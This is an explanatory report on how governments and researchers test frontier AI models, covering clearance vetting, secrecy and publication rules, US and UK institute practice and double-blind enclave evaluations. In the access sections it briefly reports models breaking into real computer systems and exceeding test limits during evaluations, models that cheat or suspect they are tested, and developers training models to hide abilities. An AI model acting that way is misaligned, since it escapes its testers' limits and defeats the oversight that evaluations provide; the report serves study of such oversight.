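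Most of the facts about Oppenheimer's Communist connections had been available to Groves. Some evidence about his conduct was new, including his admission that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the government also needed him much less by 1954, and his advice had become unwelcome. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the decision to revoke his clearance, on the grounds that the process had been flawed.

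Groves accepted a known risk because he was responsible for the bomb as well as its secrets. An official who will take the blame for a leak, but not for a late or poor evaluation, has little reason to do the same. The 1954 decision raises a different problem, which is that if a government can end an adviser's access after a disagreement over policy, other advisers may keep unwelcome views to themselves. A written explanation and an independent appeal reduce that danger, although Oppenheimer had a formal hearing and still lost.

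### The case for strict vetting

Los Alamos also had spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and a Communist, joined Peierls's atomic research in Birmingham in 1941 and soon began passing information to the Soviet Union. MI5 had an old report on his politics but discounted it, partly because it came from the Nazi authorities. Fuchs became a British subject in 1942 and reached Los Alamos in 1944 with a team of British scientists. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and historians often estimate that espionage saved their bomb program a year or two.

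A ban on foreign-born scientists would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have excluded Frisch and Peierls. It would not have stopped Theodore Hall, a young physicist from New York, or David Greenglass, an American army machinist, who both passed secrets from Los Alamos. Dividing the work between teams limited what most staff could learn, but Fuchs and Hall still gained valuable knowledge through their jobs as scientists. Questions about a person's beliefs and contacts would have been more useful than questions about birthplace, if someone had acted on the answers.

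A criminal case in 2026 raised similar fears at AI companies. On 9 October, federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer who worked for OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) reports that the charge, illegally intercepting conversations, carries up to five years in prison. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

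Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, said the incident showed how far people would go to catch up with American AI, Frudd reported in The Epoch Times. But the charge does not allege that the engineer stole trade secrets or worked for a foreign state, and his lawyer says he has seen no evidence of either. The court has yet to decide whether the engineer did what prosecutors claim. If he did, the case would support background checks and searches for hidden devices at AI companies. It would give weaker support for excluding foreign scientists from government, where vetting is already much stricter than at a private company.

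Vetting can also miss warnings that another office has on file. In 2026 Belgian authorities arrested a Canadian intern at NATO on espionage allegations. CityNews' *National security screening system can be strengthened, senior adviser to Carney says* (2026) reports that Canada's foreign ministry had given her a clearance even though the country's Public Service Commission had found in 2023 that she committed fraud in a government hiring process. A senior adviser to the prime minister has proposed a shared register of clearance information, which would address the problem more directly than making everyone wait longer.

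Governments still have good reason to be cautious about nationality. A hostile government can threaten a researcher's parents or offer the researcher a job at home, and British or American investigators can't rely on that government's police records. An unreleased model or a list of weaknesses in its safeguards could be very valuable to such a government. These risks are a good reason for strict rules for the people who handle those secrets, but most AI testing doesn't require everyone on the team to see them.

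### Clearing eight people instead of 40

Suppose an institute has chosen 40 researchers, of whom 24 (60 per cent) are eligible for clearance. That share would be optimistic for an American team drawn from recent AI graduates. If everyone needs clearance before starting, the 24 have to wait and the other 16 can never join. Over the first year, the institute loses 192 of a possible 480 person-months because those 16 are excluded, plus the time the others spend waiting.

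The alternative is to clear eight people and let the other 32 start immediately on unclassified work. The last column of the table assumes that the eight do nothing useful until their clearances arrive.

| Clearance and wait | Lost while 24 people wait | Total lost in first year, including the 16 ineligible | Lost if only eight people wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| British SC, 25 days | 20 person-months | 212 | 7 |
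| British DV, 95 days | 75 | 267 | 25 |
| US Secret, whole government, 85 days | 67 | 259 | 22 |
| US Top Secret, whole government, 148 days | 117 | 309 | 39 |
| US Top Secret, contractors, 243 days | 192 | 384 | 64 |

At the American contractor rate, the team would lose 80 per cent of its first year if everyone had to have Top Secret clearance. Requiring clearance for only eight people cuts the loss to 13 per cent, or to almost nothing if those eight begin with unclassified work. In practice the institute would replace some of the 16 with eligible people, so the totals are too high. The British figures may be too low, because they are based on a target rather than the average wait.

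Under the British targets, the institute loses far more working time to ineligibility than to delay. Even if UKSV could finish an SC check overnight, the institute would save only 20 of its 212 lost person-months.

Clearing only a smaller group creates extra work, because its members have to turn secret knowledge into instructions that uncleared colleagues can use. For example, they might ask colleagues to test a laboratory step without revealing which hostile group is stuck on it. AISI's 2026 notice describes a similar job, in which staff draw on the national security community to model threats and then write specifications for the institute's testers.

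Having only eight cleared people can also create a bottleneck. If two leave, an American contractor may wait eight months for cleared replacements and lose a quarter of its capacity for classified work in the meantime. It would be sensible to clear a few more people than the work needs and to start each application on the day the person joins, although the number of extra clearances is limited because a sponsor has to justify each one.

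### What governments have tried

The American reform programme, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018 and has recently made investigations much faster. The fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret-level investigations took an average of 163 days in spring 2025 and 67 days a year later, according to the Performance Accountability Council. However, the number of cases waiting at DCSA rose again in spring 2026, partly because continuous vetting had produced many alerts to investigate. Unresolved alerts can also stop cleared people from moving to new projects, and contractors complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving them.

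Another reform lets computers approve simple cases without a human adjudicator. By mid-2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies had adopted it. It is unlikely to do much for an academic with years of foreign travel and a dozen collaborators abroad, because a person must review such cases. It may still help indirectly by giving adjudicators more time for them.

In a GAO survey, 45 per cent of contractors said the Trusted Workforce 2.0 programme had made "no change" to their ability to manage risk when taking on new staff, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, an article reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians. Transferring people who already have a clearance is easier. Within the defence department, approving a transfer took about two days in mid-2026, so an institute that needed staff quickly could borrow cleared scientists from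 a national laboratory, though few of them may know much about frontier models.

Britain improved its vetting service mainly by managing the existing system better. Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, reports that UKSV completed a recovery programme in April 2024 and has consistently met its targets since. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme* reports that the government scrapped a more ambitious plan to redesign vetting after writing off £2.5 million.

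Few remedies address eligibility. The United States can grant a foreign expert a Limited Access Authorization, which gives access to specific information up to Secret level, but it is meant for rare cases in which no suitable citizen is available. During the war, in 1943, Britain rushed through citizenship for Frisch, a famous physicist, so that he could go to Los Alamos. A testing institute could hardly depend on rushed citizenship for a third of its staff.

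Nobody knows how many researchers security vetting drives away. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid it, but has no figures. DCSA plans to start surveying applicants in December 2027. That survey will miss people who never applied, so AISI and CAISI would learn more by also surveying the researchers who turn them down.

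## Secret results and the freedom to publish

A researcher who receives a security clearance gives up some freedom to write. Cleared Americans sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for life, and many must submit later writing on related subjects for official review. In 1980, the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets. Academics depend on publication, so before they join a project they need to know how much of it will be secret.

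### What may need to be secret

Testers have to keep their questions out of AI training data as well as secret from attackers. If a question and its answer appear online, a developer may collect them with other training text, and the next model can then score well from memory. Ordinary confidentiality is usually enough to prevent this.

A model's answers can be dangerous too. During a cyber test, for example, a model may find an unknown flaw in widely used software. Testers can publish the flaw once the software's owner has fixed it, but no similar fix exists for a working recipe for a biological weapon.

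Much of what a developer wants to hide about a new model becomes less sensitive once the model is on sale, but intelligence about a hostile group may need protection for decades because it could identify the person who supplied it. Under a blanket secrecy rule, governments may withhold a harmless test score for as long as an informant's name.

Testers can often publish a result without the sensitive material behind it. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on the simulated company network The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. These averages let readers compare the models without showing them how to carry out the attack.

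### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders know about the misconfigured router in the Zero Energy test only because AISI disclosed it. If the report had been classified, only a small group of cleared readers could have judged how much the fault mattered.

Other researchers also can't repeat a secret test. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 a public test as well, ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Anyone with the models and enough computing power can check those figures. The institutes disclosed that they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on this test alone, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models.

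Secrecy makes it harder to recruit academics, because a university can't give them much credit for papers its promotion committee isn't allowed to read. The public also has little reason to trust a favourable verdict if it doesn't know what the government tested. Two American disputes over university research in the 1970s and 1980s show how officials and academics have dealt with these problems.

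### The dispute over academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, the NSA and its foreign counterparts did most of the serious research on codes. Then mathematicians and computer scientists at American universities began to publish important results. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published some of this work. He warned that papers and conference talks on cryptography might break the rules on arms exports, which covered technical information as well as equipment. Meyer wrote as a private member and did not mention his employer. The NSA said it had not asked him to write.

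The letter alarmed universities, though nobody was prosecuted. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who had invented the encryption method now called RSA, delayed mailing their paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it. At Stanford, lawyers told Martin Hellman that the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so at a conference that October he presented the work of two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, while they stood beside him.

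In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. He could have gone to prison for discussing it. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. That May, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

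The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, therefore needed the academics' cooperation. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer, with Baum as chairman. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee could consider disagreements, but the author could still publish. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage the field.

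Researchers at American universities and companies submitted papers. Records of who took part are sparse, and much of the evidence about the results comes from the NSA. That evidence suggests the agency asked for few changes and most authors it approached agreed to them. It doesn't show how many researchers stayed out of the scheme, or avoided a subject because they expected an objection.

One well-known objection failed to keep a paper secret. In 1989 Xerox, where Merkle by then worked, sent the NSA his paper on new encryption methods. The agency objected, and Xerox decided not to publish. But the company had also sent copies to outside reviewers, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and free-speech campaigner, who posted it online. Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year.

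The voluntary scheme let the NSA point out problems that an author could not have known about. Many academics tolerated it because they kept the final decision on whether to publish. A similar scheme could work the same way for AI researchers who study public models with their own money. Researchers who test unreleased models are in a weaker position, because they usually have to accept limits on publication before they see the models.

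### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The government soon quarrelled with other scientists. In 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers at an optics conference in San Diego days before it opened, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the physicist Dale Corson, found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of American technology, but little of it from universities.

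President Reagan largely adopted the panel's approach in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research, along with industrial design and production. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the government should use classification.

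Under NSDD-189, an agency must consider classification before it awards a grant or contract. This lets a university refuse secret work at the start, before its researchers put time into results they can't publish. The directive also rules out informal restrictions on unclassified, federally funded research, except where a law such as the export-control statute requires them. Later administrations kept the policy, and the JASON advisory group recommended in 2019 that the government reaffirm it.

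NSDD-189 gives good protection to a professor with a US government grant to improve the statistics of AI testing. It gives much less to a professor who tests a company's unreleased model, because that work uses proprietary information and its results may not be the kind scientists ordinarily publish. An agency could still follow the same principle by stating in the contract, before work begins, which results the researcher may publish and when.

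### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which made secrecy central to the American testing of frontier models. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to create a testing system with other officials. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

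The agencies had to develop a classified process for testing and scoring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The section does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

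The second part is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is likely to qualify. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. The public may have to wait longer for the model. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of theft by insiders.

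Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, though this may become difficult in practice. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, warned clients that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard once most competitors have joined. The government also has other ways to apply pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

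The Research Service, which advises Congress, also found gaps in the plan. The order provided no new money and left unclear which organisations would do the technical work. The government might miss dangerous models if developers declined to join or if 30 days proved too short. Storing sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems would give foreign spies an attractive target.

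### A framework nobody outside could read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A White House official told the news site Axios that the government would not necessarily broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

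People briefed on the framework said it covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but did not clearly define "state of the art". It excluded open models, a serious gap if one becomes dangerous enough, because a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. The companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that other companies could not learn which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

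The system was in use by September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman's remark is evidence that OpenAI took part, but it doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

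The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Should the tests and the threshold be secret?

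The best argument for keeping cyber tests secret is that an adversary could use them to work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) acknowledges this risk in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, despite criticising the order. Secret questions are also harder for a developer to train on.

Keeping the threshold secret also makes the test harder to game. A developer that knows the limit is 60 per cent can adjust a model to score 59 without making it much safer. But a company acting in good faith needs to know whether its next model is likely to qualify so that it can plan the release. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know this in advance, and that outsiders had no chance to comment on the criteria, as they normally can on federal standards. The firm also expects foreign developers to worry about giving their models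 to an American intelligence agency.

Publishing a general description of the threshold would probably help honest developers more than cheats. For example, the government could announce that the threshold covers any model able to break into a defended company network without human help, while keeping the test network and the exact score secret. There is even less reason to hide the framework, because its rules on confidentiality and access can be published without revealing any test questions.

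Many critics object most to the NSA's double role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The report proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) check the tests. The NSA must consult other officials, which provides some protection, but the order gives them no power to overrule its director.

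Many regulators both write and apply standards. Hickok's comparison with medicines and cars suggests why this is more troubling here. In those fields, the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. But the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. A company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model might not know enough about the test to explain why.

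The NSA could address part of this objection without releasing any test questions. It could let cleared outside experts review the test design, and it could publish how many models it had tested, what general skills it had measured and how often reviewers had found a serious mistake. Other outsiders would still have to trust those reviewers, but they would no longer depend entirely on the people who wrote the test.

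### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI had been doing much of this work as a civilian body. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The Commerce Department soon removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

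In early June, about a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Unnamed sources in the version republished by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials and that the halt would last while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

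The sources gave two explanations for the halt. They said that the White House was worried about the security risks of powerful models, and that some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together, but did not explain the decision. Both explanations could be true, but they come from anonymous sources, some of whom are on one side of a dispute.

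The halt was incomplete at first. CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and the institutes updated it on 12 August. Both reports were mainly about Chinese models, so the restriction may have been narrower in practice than the first accounts suggested. But by 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

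Members of both parties asked the administration to explain or change course. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

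Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August. He asked why the government had blocked the reports, removed the testing agreements from the website and forced out CAISI's leaders. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, because it had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to do that research and publish it "as appropriate". Khanna asked for a reply by 1 September.

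The partial halt in July also creates a selection problem. If a government publishes the faults of foreign models but keeps its findings on domestic ones secret, readers can't compare them fairly. The Kimi K3 report partly avoided this by including scores for leading American models.

### What the British institute publishes

Britain's AISI publishes much more about the models it tests. Its 2026 reports covered American models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. In July AISI released results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and announced that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis. Announcing a test in advance makes it harder to quietly drop an unwelcome result.

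AISI also gives away some of its tools. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a program for building and running AI evaluations, under a licence that lets anyone use or change the code. University groups can use Inspect to run tests the same way AISI does, and may find faults in the software that AISI has missed. The American institute later adapted a public test of attacks on AI agents to run on Inspect, so it didn't have to build a new system.

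The UK's AISI still keeps secret some of its test questions, some of what it learns from developers, and some of its work with the security services. Outsiders can't tell how much it holds back. But it has published enough detailed reports to weaken the argument that a government must hide all its findings to test dangerous capabilities.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) divided a sensitive task between cleared and uncleared staff. They wanted a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect when someone was trying to use Claude to help make a nuclear weapon. The classifier also had to avoid flagging students of nuclear physics, doctors who use radioactive materials and people discussing arms control.

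The NNSA and Anthropic each had information that the other lacked. The NNSA's cleared experts knew which questions would matter to a weapons programme, but much of that knowledge was classified. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Anthropic knew how people used Claude but could not simply give officials its customers' private conversations.

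The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in a secure setting in 2024. Its experts used what they learned to prepare a list of warning signs that they could safely show to Anthropic's uncleared engineers. The engineers wrote hundreds of artificial prompts from the list, some dangerous and some harmless, and tested the classifier on them. Both sides then compared the results with the experts' judgement and improved the classifier. None of this required Anthropic's staff to know the secrets behind the list or the NNSA to read customers' conversations.

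Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. Those figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent.

The difference affects how well the classifier would work in ordinary use. If the test had 300 prompts, about 75 would have been harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 75, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. If the rate were only 1 per cent, and 10 of every 10,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and raise about 100 false alarms.

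The classifier raised more false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic handled this by looking at related conversations together, which made it clearer that the users were following the news. In another check, the classifier caught dangerous prompts from company testers who did not know it was running.

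The accuracy figures come from the organisations that built the classifier, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the prompts and the list of warning signs. Anthropic's engineers could check whether the classifier followed the list, but only another cleared expert could tell whether the NNSA had left something important off it.

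## Access to company models and conflicts of interest

The nuclear classifier worked because the officials and the company each had something the other needed. Government testing of unreleased models depends on a similar exchange, because neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to submit models. The terms of the exchange limit what outside researchers can find out, and any ties they have to the developer affect whether others believe their findings.

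### What each side gives and gets

The nonprofit testing group METR (2026) listed what OpenAI gave it for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can show that the model is cheating or suspects it is being tested. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the agent software and written answers to questions about risk.

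In return for access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. A company with that power can remove trade secrets, but it can also press for gentler wording, and readers can't tell which it has done.

CAISI's agreements with developers are broadly similar. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), developers give CAISI access to models before and after release. They also waive their terms of service, which would otherwise prohibit testers from trying to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). CAISI shares its results with developers in confidence, so they can fix weaknesses before customers or attackers find them. Developers also get advice from weapons and intelligence experts they could not easily hire.

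The developer's main risk is that someone on the government side leaks or steals the model. Confidentiality terms address part of this risk, and Executive Order 14409 calls for protection against theft by insiders.

Universities usually work with CAISI under a different contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). CRADAs and related data-sharing agreements let CAISI use a partner's private tests and data. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois are among the partners. The presentation mentions model access only under the agreements with developers, so a professor who contributes a test probably won't get to try it on an unreleased model.

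### The American agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk.

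In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed at least 40 evaluations, an average of about two a month since the first agreements, but it did not say how many came before the models were released. The total is therefore weak evidence of how often the government saw a model early enough to influence the developer.

The new agreements also let evaluators from other agencies take part in testing, including classified tests. Those evaluators advise CAISI through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. Its founding members in November 2024 were the defence department (including the NSA), the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says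 more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

The taskforce lets CAISI avoid the long wait for security clearances, because nuclear laboratories already employ weapons scientists who hold them. These scientists can help design a test or judge a model's answers while CAISI's staff run the model. Scientists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories on the taskforce (PNNL, 2024), can contribute without changing employer.

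One of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", so a company that gives its model to a civilian testing centre can expect defence and intelligence officials to learn what the model can do.

### British agreements and failures of access

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. But by the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Britain signed broader but legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July.

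Access has sometimes come late. Time magazine reported in August 2025 that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it, and 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promises. Testing a model after release can still lead to better safeguards, but it can't inform the decision to release it.

Early access to a model gives outside assessors more time to test it, but the model can change before release, so they also need the final version to check that their results still apply. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) and the final candidates.

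Developers sometimes have good reasons to suspend access. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations, and it paused external cyber testing. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company announced new controls and a restart on 31 August. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. AISI had a similar failure in its own July cyber challenge. A developer can therefore reasonably ask even a government tester to prove that its test network is secure, but under a voluntary agreement the developer also decides when the tester has done so.

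### Testing a model without revealing it

Ordinary access to a model exposes either the tester's questions or the developer's weights. If testers send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could read them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could then train the model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, on those tasks. Questions can also leak into training data by accident. Running the model on the tester's computers would solve this, but few developers will hand over the weights of a valuable model.

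In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on secret data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) sets out the aims of the research, which include tests where the model or the questions must stay confidential. OpenMined's published trials have been with other partners. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how its software, PySyft, works:

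1. One side rents a computer with a secure enclave, a protected area that encrypts everything in its memory. Even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the contents.
2. The enclave produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks this against the software it has agreed to trust.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its model or questions. The other side can use the fake to write code that will work with the real thing.
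4. The developer uploads the real model and the code that runs it, and the tester uploads the real questions and scoring code. Either side can hide parts of its code, but the software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Each side reviews the visible code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results only to the people both sides have chosen. It then shuts down and erases its memory.

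OpenMined first tried this with AISI and Anthropic in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of public biology data in place of real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Of that time, moving the files, running the model and returning the results took just over a minute.

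In an August 2026 trial, a nonprofit called AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

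Despite that result, the evaluators still had to place considerable trust in Google, whose model they were testing. The model relied on private code that would have been too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect everything. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it, but here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its service also verified the enclave's fingerprint.

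The method currently suits fixed sets of questions better than long cyber attacks, where people may need to watch an agent and stop it. That is difficult if neither side can see the whole test. Model size is also a problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fits on one processor, but the largest models need many, and data could leak through the connections between them. The technology won't remove the paperwork either. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) found that outside studies typically needed long legal agreements, secure premises or tight limits on the questions. Trask and his co-authors say that legal work and code review are now the main bottleneck.

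Half of the 30 people who wrote *Double Blind Evals* list Google as an employer or affiliation, and the first author lists both Google and OpenMined. It would be more reassuring if someone with no stake in the system had tried to break it, though the paper is open about the weaknesses, and the engineers who built a system are often the best people to explain it.

### Ties between researchers and developers

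Academics who test a company's model may own shares in the company, have worked there or hope to work there. Company grants are harder to judge, because the money usually goes to the university but may pay for the academic's students and computing.

American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse, an employer or a company with which they are negotiating a job. Such a matter can be a test of one company's model. The law covers professors on detail from a university and part-time advisers whom an agency appoints as special government employees.

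An exemption allows small holdings of publicly traded shares, up to $15,000 in a case about a particular company. It doesn't cover shares in private companies, such as those AI start-ups often give their staff. A separate rule normally keeps employees off cases involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. Professors who work under a university contract are usually not federal employees, so the agency has to put any equivalent rules in the contract.

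British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and their department decides how to manage those interests. For up to two years after leaving, former civil servants may need permission to take an outside job. The EU's scientific panel is stricter about current ties because its members must be independent of every AI provider.

Company money is common in academic computer science. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The share may be lower elsewhere, because these departments are unusually attractive to sponsors. A past grant also doesn't show that a professor's judgement is biased. The public evidence about conflicts of interest at the testing institutes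 themselves is mostly the career histories of a few senior people.

An institute can also have financial ties to the companies it tests. OpenAI helps fund AISI's Alignment Project, while AISI tests OpenAI's models. Even a tester that refuses payment may depend on developers in other ways. METR accepts no money for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. If a company withdrew that access after a harsh report, METR would lose something it needs for its work.

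### Would strict rules exclude too many people?

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, taken its money or considered a job there. A rule against all such ties would leave an institute with fewer candidates, some of whom would know less about how the models work. The institute might miss a danger that a former OpenAI engineer would have spotted. CAISI lost a director over past employment in April 2026, so candidates from industry also have reason to doubt that disclosure will protect them.

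An institute can keep people with conflicts of interest out of particular tests without excluding them altogether. Suppose it has 20 testers, and ten of them used to work for AI developers, two at each of five companies. Banning all former employees would leave ten testers. Barring them only from tests of their former employer's models would leave 18 for each test.

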